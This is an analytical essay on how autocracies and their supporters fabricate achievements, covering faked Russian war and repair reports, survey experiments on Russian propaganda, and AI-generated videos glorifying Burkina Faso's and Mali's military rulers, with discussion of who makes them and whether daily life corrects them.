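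AI did not create the army's habit of false reporting, which Russian military bloggers call "pretty reports". Months before the altered flag videos appeared, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) described a "pervasive culture of lying" in the army. It contrasted the army with economic officials, some of whom were telling Putin things he did not want to hear.

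In Guriev and Treisman's informational model, the ruler knows how well he governs and only the public has to guess. But a ruler whose generals report invented victories has to guess too, and he may promise the public a success he wrongly thinks he has won.

Local officials have similar reasons to fake evidence, because they often have to prove to their superiors that they have done a job. In 2016 St Petersburg officials said they had repaired a potholed footpath and published photographs of fresh asphalt, but residents said the photographs were edited (The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg City Officials Caught Trying to Fool Locals With Photoshop* (2016)). In Naberezhnye Chelny, the authorities answered complaints about uncleared snow with a photograph that had a tractor edited in, according to UNN's *In Russia, officials photoshopped a tractor to report on snow removal*.

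In January 2026, a woman in Perm asked the city to clear snow. Five months later, she received a report with summer photographs. The city blamed software that requires a photograph for every request, but its officials still had to pay a fine (BFM.ru's *Пермских чиновников оштрафовали за летние фото в ответ на январскую заявку* (2026)).

None of these cases involved AI, and claims that Russian officials routinely submit AI-made pictures of finished work go beyond the evidence. A popular clip of Russian officials opening a road that turns out to be a roll of fake asphalt is AI-made and came from a TikTok account that posts memes (Thompson, 2026, *FAKE AI Video Shows Ribbon Cutting Ceremony For Fictional Asphalt Road*). The documented AI case comes from Ukraine, so the temptation is not limited to officials in dictatorships. In Lviv, a contractor sent the district administration an AI-generated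 photograph of a pruned tree, and an employee posted it as proof of the work (Kravchenko, *In Lviv, district administration employees were reprimanded for an AI-generated photo*).

A simple example suggests how much AI changes an official's temptation to fake progress. Suppose an official who admits that a road is unfinished loses a bonus worth 10. Faking a photograph takes effort worth 3, and getting caught brings a penalty worth 30. The official gains by faking if the chance of getting caught is below 23 per cent. If AI cuts the effort to nothing, that threshold rises to 33 per cent. AI would matter more if it made fakes harder to spot, unlike the tractor. But an inspector who visits the road would catch even a convincing fake.

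Residents who complain about a road can see whether it has been repaired, so a doctored photograph of the repair mainly deceives a ministry hundreds of miles away. When the central government punishes the official responsible, it can take the credit. In 2018 the People's Front, a movement that Putin founded, exposed photographs doctored to show that a landfill in the Saratov region had been cleared. The official responsible lost his job, but the landfill had grown, according to Euronews (2018).

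### Who still believes

*How Propaganda Works* (Shirikov, 2022) found from surveys in many countries that people in autocracies trust their media more, on average, than people in democracies do. If long exposure to false claims wore out belief, they should trust their media less. Some of them may be afraid to admit distrust, but a field experiment in Russia gives similar evidence from what people said they did.

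Shortly before the March 2018 presidential election, the television presenter Vladimir Solovyov released an online film in which Putin discussed his role in world politics. The year before, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had released a film about the hidden wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev. Rochlitz, Schoors and Zakharov (2023), in *Can Authoritarian Propaganda Compete with the Opposition on Social Media?*, had pollsters telephone 1,533 people in six medium-sized cities and ask how they planned to vote. The callers then told a random third about the pro-Putin film and another third about Navalny's, and sent them links. After the election, 862 people said how they had voted. The table shows, in percentage points, how each message changed the share who reported voting for Putin.

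| People interviewed | Told about the pro-Putin film | Told about Navalny's film |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No change | −9 |
| Got news only offline | +12 or +15 (the paper gives both) | −10 |
| Got some news online | No clear change | −9 |
| Got news only offline and disliked the government's performance | +23 | No clear change |
| Got some news online and disliked the government's performance | −16 | No clear change |

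Solovyov made the film for internet users, but it won over only people who relied on television and newspapers, which the state largely controlled. These people had presumably been exposed to the most official claims, so the result counts against the idea that exposure weakens belief. However, people who stop believing television may also stop watching it, which would leave a trusting audience. The offline group had only 212 people, or about 70 for each version of the call, and the groups in the last two rows were even smaller, so those figures are rough.

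The calls may also have worked partly by telling people how others had reacted to the films. The callers mentioned that the pro-Putin film had over a million views, and that Navalny's had 26 million and had set off protests across the country. Even people who never opened the link learned that many other Russians were angry, and Buckley and colleagues later found that this kind of news lowers support for Putin.

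*Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, the four-week study of Russian television described earlier, also suggests why support for the regime fell even among people who analysed only state channels. They first paid closer attention to programmes they already knew, without learning anything new from a rival source, and then began to watch more independent news. The effects occurred mainly among people who were already somewhat sceptical. Trust in state media held up, so people can evidently turn against a government without losing trust in the channels that praise it.

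This suggests that many falsehoods in state propaganda go unnoticed because people pay little attention to it. Viewers who half-listen to a bulletin over dinner do not compare it with last month's. Falsehoods in cheap AI clips may go unnoticed for the same reason, since people scroll past the clips in seconds, but a clip that hardly anyone examines probably doesn't persuade many people either.

### Does disbelief keep people passive?

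A government might benefit even when people don't believe it. People who conclude that everyone lies would have no reason to prefer the opposition's account, and no cause would seem worth the risk of protesting. Many Russians use a stock phrase about the war, roughly "it's all complicated, and we don't know the whole truth". Wedeen described something similar in Syria's civil war, where the volume of contradictory claims gave the regime's critics an excuse not to commit themselves.

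The Russian state encourages such doubt by imitating fact-checkers. During the pandemic it launched websites and social media channels that labelled criticism fake, and after the invasion of Ukraine it added television programmes such as *Anti-Fake*. It also warns about AI. Диалог Регионы ("Dialogue Regions", 2026), a Kremlin-linked organisation, counted 24 deepfakes on the Russian internet in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025.

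In autumn 2023 researchers registered their predictions and then tested the effect of such debunking on 2,949 Russians. Each participant read a news post about either a Russian missile strike in Ukraine or inflation, slanted for or against the government. Some then read a second post that denounced the first as fake. This second post imitated the state's "anti-fake" channels when the first was against the government, and independent fact-checkers when it was in favour.

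Both kinds of reply made the original post less believable, by about a quarter of a point on a short rating scale. The state-style reply to the missile story had the largest effect, at nearly half a point. Trust in the media in general did not change. But people who had read a reply were more inclined to say that the war was too complicated to blame on anyone, by 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to +2. This increase occurred only among the regime's critics, and it was 0.36 points among people critical of Putin. Supporters had less need for such an excuse, since most already blamed the West or Ukraine.

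This evidence isn't enough to support the cynicism argument. Independent fact-checks also made people less certain, so the uncertainty seems to have come from the contradiction between sources, whichever source was right. Taken separately, neither reply to the missile story had a statistically significant effect on blame. The researchers didn't ask whether people would vote or protest, so the claim that uncertainty makes people passive remains a guess.

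Navalny's film is the best evidence against the argument. It reduced voting for Putin among people who had been satisfied with the government. State television had spent years teaching them to distrust the government's critics, but they still responded to a specific, documented accusation. What looks like general cynicism may also be loyalty. In 2022 a Russian pensioner told interviewers that he could easily spot fakes, and that footage of the civilians whom Russian soldiers had killed in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was one. He believed the state's "fact-checkers" and repeated their claim that the bodies were staged.

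Passive citizens may also suit a government less well in wartime, when it needs people to enlist and officers to report honestly. The "pretty reports" show the effect of cynicism inside the state, where an officer who assumes that every other unit exaggerates its gains has little reason to admit a retreat.

### What the polls measure

Russians' approval of Putin has stayed high through all this. The Levada Center, the independent pollster that conducted Rochlitz and colleagues' interviews, found that it rose from 71 per cent in February 2022 to 83 per cent in March, just after the full-scale invasion, and stayed at about 80 per cent or higher until the end of 2025. In the fact-checking experiment, only about 62 per cent of respondents said they supported him, but they were younger, more urban and much better educated than the population, and they could also answer that they were unsure.

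Researchers who study Russia disagree about how far to trust such numbers. Earlier list experiments found little sign that people overstated their support for Putin, but one conducted in 2022 found that they overstated their support for the invasion. Later checks by other methods found little dishonesty on either question. The results may also be skewed by who agrees to answer, since supporters may feel safer talking to a pollster and some critics may be especially keen to have their opinion counted. The polls show large changes over time more reliably than exact levels of support, but even a large change may be partly pretence, as Hale concluded about the rise in 2014.

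The timing of that rise and the one in 2022 suggests that much of Putin's support does not rest on performance. A government cannot improve clinics or wages in a month, and sanctions were hurting the economy in March 2022. A rally around the leader in a confrontation with the West explains both increases better.

Russians also seem to separate the president from the government's results. In the 2023 experiment, only 35 per cent supported United Russia, the ruling party, compared with 62 per cent for Putin. Earlier research found that people credit the president with successes and blame parliament and ministers for failures. If so, exposing a fake photograph of a cleared landfill hurts the mayor and perhaps the party but hardly affects Putin, whose support is harder to lose.

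Some propaganda draws on both kinds of support. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, describes bulletins that celebrated two Russian figure skaters' world records and a MiG-29 fighter's display at a French air show. These achievements gave viewers pride in being Russian, not a service from their government. A faked triumph of this kind would have to compete with plenty of real ones.

The flag videos are different because the army either did or did not capture the village. The people who follow the war most closely, including its supporters, can check them. According to The Insider, a pro-war Russian channel mocked a commander who had used flag videos to hide lost territory until one showed a soldier whose feet did not touch the ground. Russians who support the war because Russia is winning have more reason to mind this than those who think the war is just, and the approval question does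 not distinguish between them.

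## Burkina Faso and Mali: what the videos claim and who makes them

Russian officers and officials who fake successes usually have jobs to protect, but many of the people who invent successes for Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, have never worked for him and live in other countries. Some admire him, and some want advertising money. Others belong to groups his ministers publicly praise, or to Russian networks with their own aims. This makes it hard to tell whether any particular video is government propaganda.

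### The captain and his critics

Traoré was a 34-year-old captain when he seized power in September 2022, eight months after helping another officer overthrow the elected president. He promised to restore security against jihadist insurgents and reject French influence. According to Olaigbe, he deliberately echoes Thomas Sankara, the revolutionary officer who gave Burkina Faso its name, defied France and died in a coup in 1987. In early 2023 Traoré's government gave French special forces a month to leave, and in June 2026 it broke off diplomatic relations with France. It has moved closer to Russia and formed an alliance with the military governments of Mali and Niger.

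Some of the admiration for Traoré is real. CJID, a media centre that investigates disinformation in West Africa, reports in *Inside the AI-driven Propaganda Elevating Burkina Faso’s Leader, Ibrahim Traore* that the crowd at the swearing-in of Ghana's president in January 2025 cheered Traoré in front of at least 21 heads of state.

Critics at home take serious risks. The newspaper editor Atiana Serge Oulon disappeared in June 2024 after armed men took him from his house. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) says the authorities held and abused him and dozens of others in a makeshift jail (Associated Press, *Burkina Faso junta secretly detained journalist and others, advocacy group says*, 2026). The government has also suspended independent news outlets, which leaves fewer reporters to check online claims about it.

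### An Algerian housing estate

In March 2025 a Facebook page called Inspirational Ark Africa posted a video of high-rise blocks under construction, with a voiceover praising Traoré and a caption that read Burkina Faso was "being transformed". A Nigerian influencer known as MC Ebua runs the page, which has about 200,000 followers. A TikTok account with a similar following posted a version of the video and said the president was giving free homes to residents of the capital.

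Oluwafemi (2025), in *REVEALED*, an investigation for the Nigerian fact-checkers CableCheck, ran a reverse image search on stills from the video. The search led to a TikTok account that had posted clips of the same kind of buildings with the hashtags "AADL" and "Algeria", some captioned "Tizi Ouzou", an Algerian city. AADL is Algeria's state housing agency, and its Facebook page showed blocks with similar designs and colours. Algeria's state news agency had also filmed the construction.

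One of the Algerian clips dates from 4 February 2025, about a month before the Facebook video. Oluwafemi writes at one point that the pro-Traoré version began circulating in March 2024, which would make it older than the original, but this looks like a mistake for 2025. Taipei Times (2025) located the site in Tizi Ouzou two weeks before Oluwafemi did.

This fabricated achievement didn't require AI. It used real footage of buildings, so AI-detection software would have found nothing, and a law like China's would not have required a label. But Oluwafemi could find the original footage. If the housing estate had been AI-generated, there would have been no original to find, and a fact-checker would have had to show that nothing stands on the supposed site, which is difficult in a country where reporters can't travel or publish freely.

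Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso*, an American commentary from June 2025, accuses Traoré himself of taking the Algerian footage and claiming credit for the project, but offers no proof. Oluwafemi's search for the source ended at social media accounts, one of them run by a Nigerian.

### Taxes, satellites and a crowd in Belgrade

Other videos of fabricated achievements combine real and artificial material. On 1 April 2025 a TikTok account posted a bulletin in which an AI-made newscaster announced that Traoré had abolished taxes and that Elon Musk was considering moving businesses to Burkina Faso. The bulletin drew 149,000 likes. The makers had doctored footage of Traoré at a school prize-giving in August 2024, where he did not mention tax. The country's 2025 finance law introduced a tax on people who sell goods and services online.

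A trader in Ouagadougou would know that she was still paying tax. The commenters Oluwafemi found praising Traoré were from Ghana, Uganda, South Africa and Zimbabwe, so they could not check the bulletin against their own experience.

New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* reports that videos also show Traoré creating smartphones and launching satellites, and that he did neither. People in Ivory Coast shared a video of him opening a cement plant and falsely claimed that he had announced a cut in cement prices. This claim is harder to correct than one about an invented plant, because a viewer who looks it up will find that he did attend an opening.

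Some boasts about Burkina Faso are made without images. The Nigerian comedian Doctall Kingsley, who has more than four million TikTok followers, said in April 2025 that countries such as Nigeria and Kenya would be borrowing from Burkina Faso within six months. CJID's *The Propaganda Machines Selling Burkina Faso as Africa’s Economic Miracle* notes that nearly a year later, an International Monetary Fund report showed the country seeking Western financial help.

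Footage from another country can also be used to exaggerate a leader's popularity. On 30 April 2025, Traoré's supporters held a solidarity rally in Ouagadougou. Within a day, accounts were sharing a video of a far larger crowd and saying that the world was behind him. The crowd was in Belgrade, where Serbians had marched against their president in March after a station roof collapse killed 15 people. Oluwafemi recognised the city's St Mark's Church in the picture.

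### Speeches and songs

In one widely shared fake speech, Traoré asks why the continent that supplies the world's cobalt can't afford mobile phones. New Lines Magazine puts the speech's audience at more than 26 million. One viewer commented, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us."

A second invented speech shows how a video can lose its synthetic-media label. It lasts more than 25 minutes, and one copy on Facebook collected 626,000 likes. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) matched the creases in Traoré's uniform to a photograph taken at a summit in St Petersburg in July 2023. Software had probably animated the whole speech from that photograph. The voice hardly pauses for breath and gives his age as 34, when he was 37. The earliest copy Full Fact found was on YouTube, where the uploader had marked it as synthetic. The description there called it "entirely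 fictional content created for entertainment purposes only", but also the "full speech" that the mainstream media wanted to hide.

The disclaimer may have protected the uploader, but it could not help people who came across the speech elsewhere. The label experiments described earlier all tested viewers who were shown a label, but many viewers probably never see one once a video spreads to other platforms.

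The songs are less like evidence. In one, an artificial R. Kelly sits at a piano and prays for "a soldier in a holy fight". Others show Beyoncé, Eminem or Justin Bieber supporting Traoré, or Selena Gomez sobbing on her knees in a bulletproof vest. New Lines Magazine found channels that reuse the same lyrics with different melodies and stars. *How influencers dey use deepfakes, celebrities and misinformation*, a BBC report in Nigerian Pidgin by Nwonwu, Ngige and Alo, describes Beyoncé in combat gear riding on an armoured vehicle and reports that such videos have flooded social media in Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya.

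Other AI-made videos portray Traoré as persecuted, claiming that the United States plans to arrest him and that he was trapped in the Nigerian president's residence on French orders. These videos don't credit him with any achievement, but they make him look important enough to threaten powerful countries.

### How many people watch

The published view counts are very large, but they come from overlapping samples, so they can't be summed. Some come from the BBC's *'Predstavili je kao El Dorado'* (2026), the Serbian edition of Olaronke Alo's report on influencers who visit Burkina Faso.

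| Content | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Traoré rides through a crowd in an armoured vehicle (30-second clip, YouTube) | More than 40 million | BBC |
| AI-made picture of Traoré as a small child in uniform, mixed with recent photographs | More than 20 million | BBC |
| 133 videos on one YouTube channel, in under a year | 71.5 million | CJID |
| The 25 most viewed videos from 45 TikTok accounts | 95 million | New Lines Magazine |
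| The ten most viewed videos on each of five YouTube channels | 5.2 million | New Lines Magazine |

Only 15 of the 45 TikTok accounts that drew the 95 million views featured Traoré. Another 15 featured Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and 15 featured his enemy Hemedti. New Lines Magazine did not report how many views each man's accounts received, so Traoré's share could be most of the 95 million or very little of it.

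Views are also concentrated in a few videos. The top 25 averaged 3.8 million views. The next 75 had 49 million between them, or about 650,000 each, and 22 of the 45 accounts had no video in the top 100. New Lines Magazine looked at 560 YouTube videos on five channels, and the 50 most viewed averaged only about 100,000 views.

The channel with 71.5 million views has about 60,000 subscribers, which works out at nearly 1,200 views per subscriber. People who chose to follow the channel can't account for more than a small part of that. YouTube's recommendations probably brought in most of the rest, along with any paid promotion or automated viewing. (The clip with 40 million views is on a channel that seems to be based in the United States.)

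Burkina Faso has about 23 million people and has long conducted official business in French, while the celebrities in the songs mostly sing in English. This and the comments from Ghana and Zimbabwe suggest that much of the audience is abroad. Foreign viewers have no say in whether Traoré stays in power, but their admiration could help him if it reaches Burkinabè who take pride in having a famous president.

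### Admirers and businesses

Paul Mucheke Wangechi, a 27-year-old digital marketer in Kenya, runs a YouTube channel called The Sahel Informer on his own initiative. He told New Lines Magazine that AI makes his work cheaper and easier, that he is "just an African crusader", and that people who use AI should not "make up things that are not there".

Other producers are running a business. Several accounts in New Lines Magazine's sample sold courses on how to profit from viral AI videos. CJID found dozens of YouTube channels repeating identical or nearly identical scripts about the Sahel rising, the West losing and Burkina Faso leading the way, which it calls a coordinated system. The wording alone isn't enough to determine whether the scripts came from a single client, one operator with many channels, or strangers copying whatever had just worked.

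The same difficulty arose in DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin*, a study from August 2024, before the main surge. It examined twelve French-language accounts, at least eight of which seemed to use AI narration, usually over pictures taken from real news outlets. Ten posted nearly identical material. On one day, two of them published the same praise of Putin with the same photograph, narration and hashtags, changing only the text colour. Some accounts rebranded reports from RT, the Russian state broadcaster that TikTok had banned.

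Two of the twelve accounts linked to a Burkinabè marketing agency's website builder, and a related YouTube channel advertised a furniture cleaner. DFRLab concluded that such accounts might have been run for profit rather than influence, although the activity as a whole looks like a Russian operation.

The study also found that labelling was inconsistent. One account, FasoMediaTV, labelled at least 140 of its videos as AI-generated but left many similar ones unlabelled. It posted one video three times, twice with the label and once without. The unlabelled copy had different dimensions, possibly to avoid detection.

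By 2026 some influencers were travelling to Burkina Faso to see it for themselves. Mena Ohure, a 31-year-old Nigerian on a third visit, walked up to a large hospital in Bobo-Dioulasso, the country's second-largest city, and told viewers they would think it was Europe. The video has half a million views. Afam Orji, another Nigerian, made a 40-hour journey twice in less than a year to show the capital's streets and buildings to 30,000 followers.

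These visitors film real things, but their videos can still mislead because they show the capital and other places visitors can reach, while the fighting is mostly elsewhere. Some told their audiences that the media exaggerate the security problem. Their videos may be more convincing than any made with an avatar.

Volunteers and freelancers can also leave. Ibrahima Maïga, a Burkinabè influencer who was for years one of Traoré's most fervent online supporters, announced in November 2026 that he was stepping back, according to PlaneteAfrique's *Burkina Faso : Ibrahima Maïga prend ses distances avec l’entourage de I.Traoré*.

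### The government's online battalions

The best evidence of official involvement concerns the BIR-C, or "rapid communication intervention battalion", whose members say they are ordinary citizens who came together spontaneously. In July 2026 an RSF investigation described an organised "digital militia" that it said Traoré had created when he took power. Its members include activists, people close to the government, many anonymous accounts and a serving minister, according to allAfrica's *RSF accuse Ibrahim Traoré de posséder une «milice numérique»* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report.

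That report says RSF did not reveal the minister's identity, but *Désinformation au Burkina* (2026), from the Ivorian outlet PlaneteAfrique, says it did. According to this account, RSF found the telephone number of Burkina Faso's defence minister, Célestin Simporé, in leaked messages from a WhatsApp group. He had asked members to make people believe that a number belonging to Ivory Coast's defence minister had been found on a captured "terrorist". *Milice numérique et désinformation*, on the Togolese government website République Togolaise, also names Simporé. If the account is right, a minister directed at least one false rumour, but it attacked a neighbouring country and involved no video or invented success.

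On 3 August the communication minister, Pingdwendé Gilbert Ouédraogo, said at a flag-raising ceremony that he was proud of the BIR-C's work, told its members that the government saluted them, and called on the whole population to defend it online, according to RFI's *Burkina Faso* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso's Junta Escalates Attack on Information* reports that these groups flood social media with coordinated messages that promote a cult of personality around Traoré and spread hatred of the Fulani, an ethnic group. But the groups' best-documented activity is harassment. RSF lists intimidation, insults, misused pictures and online raids, chiefly against journalists. Harassment helps the government display power more than it helps it fabricate achievements. A Burkinabè reporter who sees a minister salute the people threatening her learns more about the government's real strength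 than she could from any number of cheap videos.

### How far the evidence of direction goes

Some writers go further and blame the government for the AI-made videos themselves. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US Defense Department research institution, says that Traoré's two brothers, who run the government's digital and communications policy, orchestrate the claims about his achievements with help from Russian advisers. Olaigbe writes that Traoré has used deepfakes to hide his record. But ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, says it is not clear who made the Beyoncé video.

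No published document appears to tie Burkina Faso's government to a particular AI-made video of an invented achievement, such as a satellite launch, though a government that organises supporters, salutes them and jails reporters could certainly commission one. The known makers include Nigerians and Kenyans with their own reasons for making the videos. Songs aimed at English speakers would be a strange priority for a ministry worried about opinion in Ouagadougou, though they would make more sense if the aim were fame abroad. It seems most likely that the government directs some of the French-language campaigning at home and benefits from a foreign trade in videos that it neither ordered nor needs to pay for.

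### Russian money

People who study the region often name Russia as the main producer. Confidence Isaiah-MacHarry, an analyst at the Nigerian consultancy SBM Intelligence, told CableCheck that a "Russian troll factory" was the most important immediate cause of the fake posts about Traoré. The Nigerian journalist Philip Obaji told reporters that Russian propaganda units produce the content and pass it to influencers through middlemen.

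Obaji has documented a similar arrangement for text. American University in Bulgaria's *Africa's Ghost Reporters* (2025) reports that, working with Al Jazeera, he exposed more than 200 articles in African newspapers published under the names of journalists who were dead or had never existed. He traced payments and messages to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, according to the same article.

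Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) examined 75 leaked Russian memos, mostly from 2024, about the propaganda work of Wagner and its successor. They show that the operation spent millions persuading websites and journalists to publish its stories. The writers also claimed to be directing the policies of friendly governments, but checks did not support this. They wanted their budget renewed, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, so their claims are poor evidence of what the campaigns achieved. The memos also record payments for articles more than for videos of Traoré.

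Sources often cite a figure of 19 Russian disinformation campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives this as a count up to March 2024, and Bakary Sambe, who directs the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, gave the same number in September 2026. The figure therefore probably excludes everything since the surge, and most of the campaigns it includes began before convincing AI video was available.

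### Mali

Assimi Goïta, the officer who has ruled Mali since 2021, also appears as a national saviour in AI-made videos, though reporters have paid them much less attention than Traoré's. The evidence that the state and its allies use AI is stronger in Mali than in Burkina Faso. *Algorithms at War*, published by the Timbuktu Institute in September 2026, examines how each side in Mali's war uses generative AI. According to allAfrica's *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information War* (2026), the study describes "state-level, professionalised and systematic adoption" by Mali's authorities and by Africa Corps, the Russian force that replaced Wagner there.

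The videos are about whether the military government is winning, which is what matters most to it. On 25 April 2026 jihadists and Tuareg separatists attacked together, killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, and drove Malian and Russian troops out of the northern town of Kidal. Sambe says that deepfakes and coordinated campaigns followed, portraying Africa Corps favourably and avoiding the appearance of defeat. Other content in the study, some of it with nearly five million views, shows Malian forces beating their enemies. Russian paramilitaries also used AI to spread the claim that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers.

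Sambe calls Africa Corps the best-documented case in the study, so the finding about the Malian authorities may rest on less evidence. Goïta needs Malians to think that the army is winning, while Africa Corps needs Goïta to think that Russian help is worth having. A fake video of a victory could serve both aims, but it could also mislead Goïta, much as fake flag videos may have misled Putin.

Mali's other armed groups also use AI tools. Supporters of the separatists invented a Tuareg fighter, Azzghim, and many people shared his supposed attacks on Africa Corps before researchers noticed flaws in the picture. JNIM, the jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, has so far made little more than posters. *Mali : JNIM, FLA, Russie… l'IA ouvre une nouvelle guerre de l'information* (2026), an article on the same study, notes that the separatist material is harder to attribute than the Russian material.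 Malians who doubt videos of government victories therefore have good reason to doubt the enemy's videos too.

### Viewers who know

John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, knows that some of the Traoré speeches he shares are fictional. "Even if they're not real, they speak to a truth I feel inside," he told New Lines Magazine. He says people are tired of the same kind of leadership and that Western media rarely say anything good about Africa.

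Mutuma fits the affirmation account well, because he enjoys the videos and finds his views confirmed in them without needing them to be true. But Shirikov's theory concerns people who support their own ruler, and Mutuma is a Kenyan who dislikes his own leaders. He loses nothing by sharing a fake speech by a foreign president, and it lets him criticise politicians at home. A Burkinabè whose village has lost its school may find it harder to treat fiction as a deeper truth. Mutuma was also talking to a journalist investigating fakes, so he may have preferred to say he never minded rather than admit he was taken in.

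Other people do seem to believe the videos. The journalist Samira Sawlani said that friends in Kenya with little interest in politics repeated lines from WhatsApp and Instagram about Traoré "bringing real change". Her landlady, a woman in her sixties, wished that Kenya "had someone like that". They had no way of checking the videos and treated them as information, as Guriev and Treisman's model would predict. The same video can therefore misinform some viewers and comfort others who know it is false.

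The African fact-checker Bilal Tairou thinks Traoré's popularity is shallower than it looks, and that social media has "made a small message look louder than it is". Opinion surveys, which the next section covers, can test that better than comments can.

### A real speech that a journalist called fake

Fakes also target the Sahel governments. A joint investigation by Radio France Internationale and France 24 found a network that had taken part in at least ten disinformation campaigns, including a false story about the sale of a Burkinabè power plant and a deepfake of Simporé, according to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*. When fakes come from every side, true reports become easy to dismiss.

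According to West Africa Weekly's *FACT CHECK*, Collins Nabiswa, a Kenyan journalist with BBC Monitoring, mistook a real speech by Traoré for a fabrication. On X, he called a clip of Traoré addressing the civilian volunteers who fight alongside the army a "fake AI video". When users pointed to the French original, he replied that Traoré had made "no such speech either in French or in any other local language". But Traoré had given the speech in Ouagadougou on 23 May 2024, and a local station, BF1 Télévision, had posted the full recording on YouTube.

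West Africa Weekly is openly hostile to Western media, and its article includes no reply from Nabiswa or the BBC. It does concede that the sound in the viral clip was synthetic, because somebody had used AI to translate the speech into English and imitate Traoré's voice. A careful listener could easily have noticed something wrong with it. If the article quotes Nabiswa correctly, Nabiswa wrongly inferred from the artificial voice that the event itself had never happened. Nabiswa also accused the Burkinabè government of paying influencers to spread AI-made propaganda, but a genuine speech with an AI translation is no evidence for that.

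The clip is close to what Daepp and colleagues call an "auth fake", a politician's real words in another language, but nobody has shown that Traoré approved it. A labelling rule would put the same mark on this clip and the invented speech about cobalt, although only the clip reports something he said. A label that said only "AI-generated" would have encouraged Nabiswa's error.

West Africa Weekly used the episode to argue that Western-funded fact-checkers are a leading source of disinformation. Traoré's admirers can now cite one real mistake whenever someone debunks a false claim about a housing estate. The recording that settled the matter came from a television station in Burkina Faso, where the government has been suspending independent outlets since 2022.

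## Can daily life correct a false achievement?

When a government closes newspapers, people can still check its claims against what they see around them. A family in Ouagadougou knows whether its lights are on, but an admirer in Papua New Guinea has only the video. If daily life corrects propaganda, false achievements should persuade people who see them only on a screen but not people who live with the government's results. Burkina Faso and Mali allow a rough test, because outsiders have measured what their military governments have delivered.

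### Burkina Faso's record

Burkina Faso has made real economic gains. The World Bank estimates that its economy grew 5.3 per cent in 2025, up from 4.8 per cent in 2024, according to Agence Afrique's *La Banque mondiale salue la résilience remarquable de l’économie du Burkina Faso* (2026). The population grows by about 2.2 per cent a year, so income per person rose by roughly 3 per cent. The government's own figures show the budget deficit falling from 856 billion CFA francs to 334 billion (about $583 million) over the same year, according to Xinhua's *Burkina Faso's economy grows 5.3 pct in 2025* (2026).

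Some of this is good policy and some is luck. According to Agence Afrique's *Le FMI prévoit une croissance de 4,8% en 2027 au Burkina Faso* (2026), an IMF mission that visited in October and November 2026 expected growth of 4.4 per cent that year and 4.8 per cent in 2027. Its head credited mining reforms as well as high gold prices and output, and said that fertiliser, irrigation, repaired dams and new boreholes had softened the effect of poor rains. The government has taken over much of the gold industry, but it does not set the world price. Citizens who can't separate luck from skill will give Traoré credit for both, as they would in Guriev and Treisman's model.

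Public services in Burkina Faso have improved in places. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Burkina Faso* (2026), which covers the two years to January 2025, lists new solar plants, a hydroelectric plant at the Samandeni dam and 15 free mobile clinics. The state also retook about 10 per cent of the country's territory. But jihadist groups still controlled about 30 per cent in late 2024, and attacks and heavy rain had damaged many roads and bridges. The country ranks 186th of 193 on the United Nations' Human Development Index.

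The claim about debt is harder to judge. The foundation's summary repeats, without comment, a government announcement that the country had cleared its external debt of $4.7 billion. Yet in November 2026 the government reached a preliminary deal with the IMF worth 51.8 billion CFA francs, or about $90 million, according to PressAfrik's *Burkina Faso – FMI* (2026). The deal was part of the sixth review of an existing loan programme, so the country owed money abroad. If a specialist reference work can repeat the announcement without questioning it, a farmer has little chance of noticing that it is false.

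### What people can see from where they live

The table sorts parts of Burkina Faso's record by who could check a claim about them without help from a journalist or an official.

| Subject | Record | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 19.5% of people had access in 2022; new plants have opened since | Every household |
| Schools | Closures fell from 6,149 in May 2023 to about 4,000 in June 2024 | Parents, for their own school |
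| Territory | Jihadists held about 30% in late 2024 | People who live there or travel through |
| Economic growth | 5.3% in 2025 | Nobody, since a household knows only its own income |
| External debt | The government announced that it had cleared the debt, but still borrows from the IMF | Lenders and officials |

A mother can refute a claim that her local school has reopened, but not a claim that 2,000 others have. Economic growth is even harder to see, because a farming family whose income swings by a fifth with the rains can't feel the difference between 5 and 8 per cent growth. People also can't see for themselves how many satellites Burkina Faso has.

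Security lies somewhere between the two. Villagers know who controls their road, but Burkinabè media have largely stopped reporting attacks since May 2023, so a civil servant in the capital may know little about a garrison 200 kilometres away. In December 2024 a minister announced that more than a million displaced people had gone home, without giving an exact figure. A displaced family knows whether it has returned but can't check the total from its own experience.

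Real gains may also make false ones easier to believe. A farmer with a new borehole has some reason to trust a government that claims to have opened a hospital three provinces away. On this reasoning, a regime benefits most from fabrication when it mixes invented achievements with real ones that people have seen for themselves, though none of the experiments described earlier tested such a mixture.

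### Mali's army and Mali's fuel

On 21 September 2026, the eve of Mali's national holiday, Assimi Goïta described a country that had regained its sovereignty and built up its army. On 18 September, JNIM had attacked a post on the edge of the capital, Bamako, and on 19 September it had sent explosive drones against the town of Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

Militant attacks killed 3,435 people in Mali in the first seven months of 2026, 35 per cent more than in the same months of 2024, according to ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026), an Associated Press report. Analysts quoted there think things have gone worse under military rule than under the civilian governments before it. Economic growth is also sluggish and the government is struggling to deliver services, according to a World Bank analysis cited in The African Mirror's *Winning hearts and power*.

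Few Malians saw the army retreat from Kidal, so a video could present the retreat as a victory to most of the country. A video could not as easily hide the fuel shortages caused by JNIM's blockade on imports, because drivers in Bamako can see empty pumps for themselves. The blockade began in 2025 and was still disrupting supplies to the city in July 2026.

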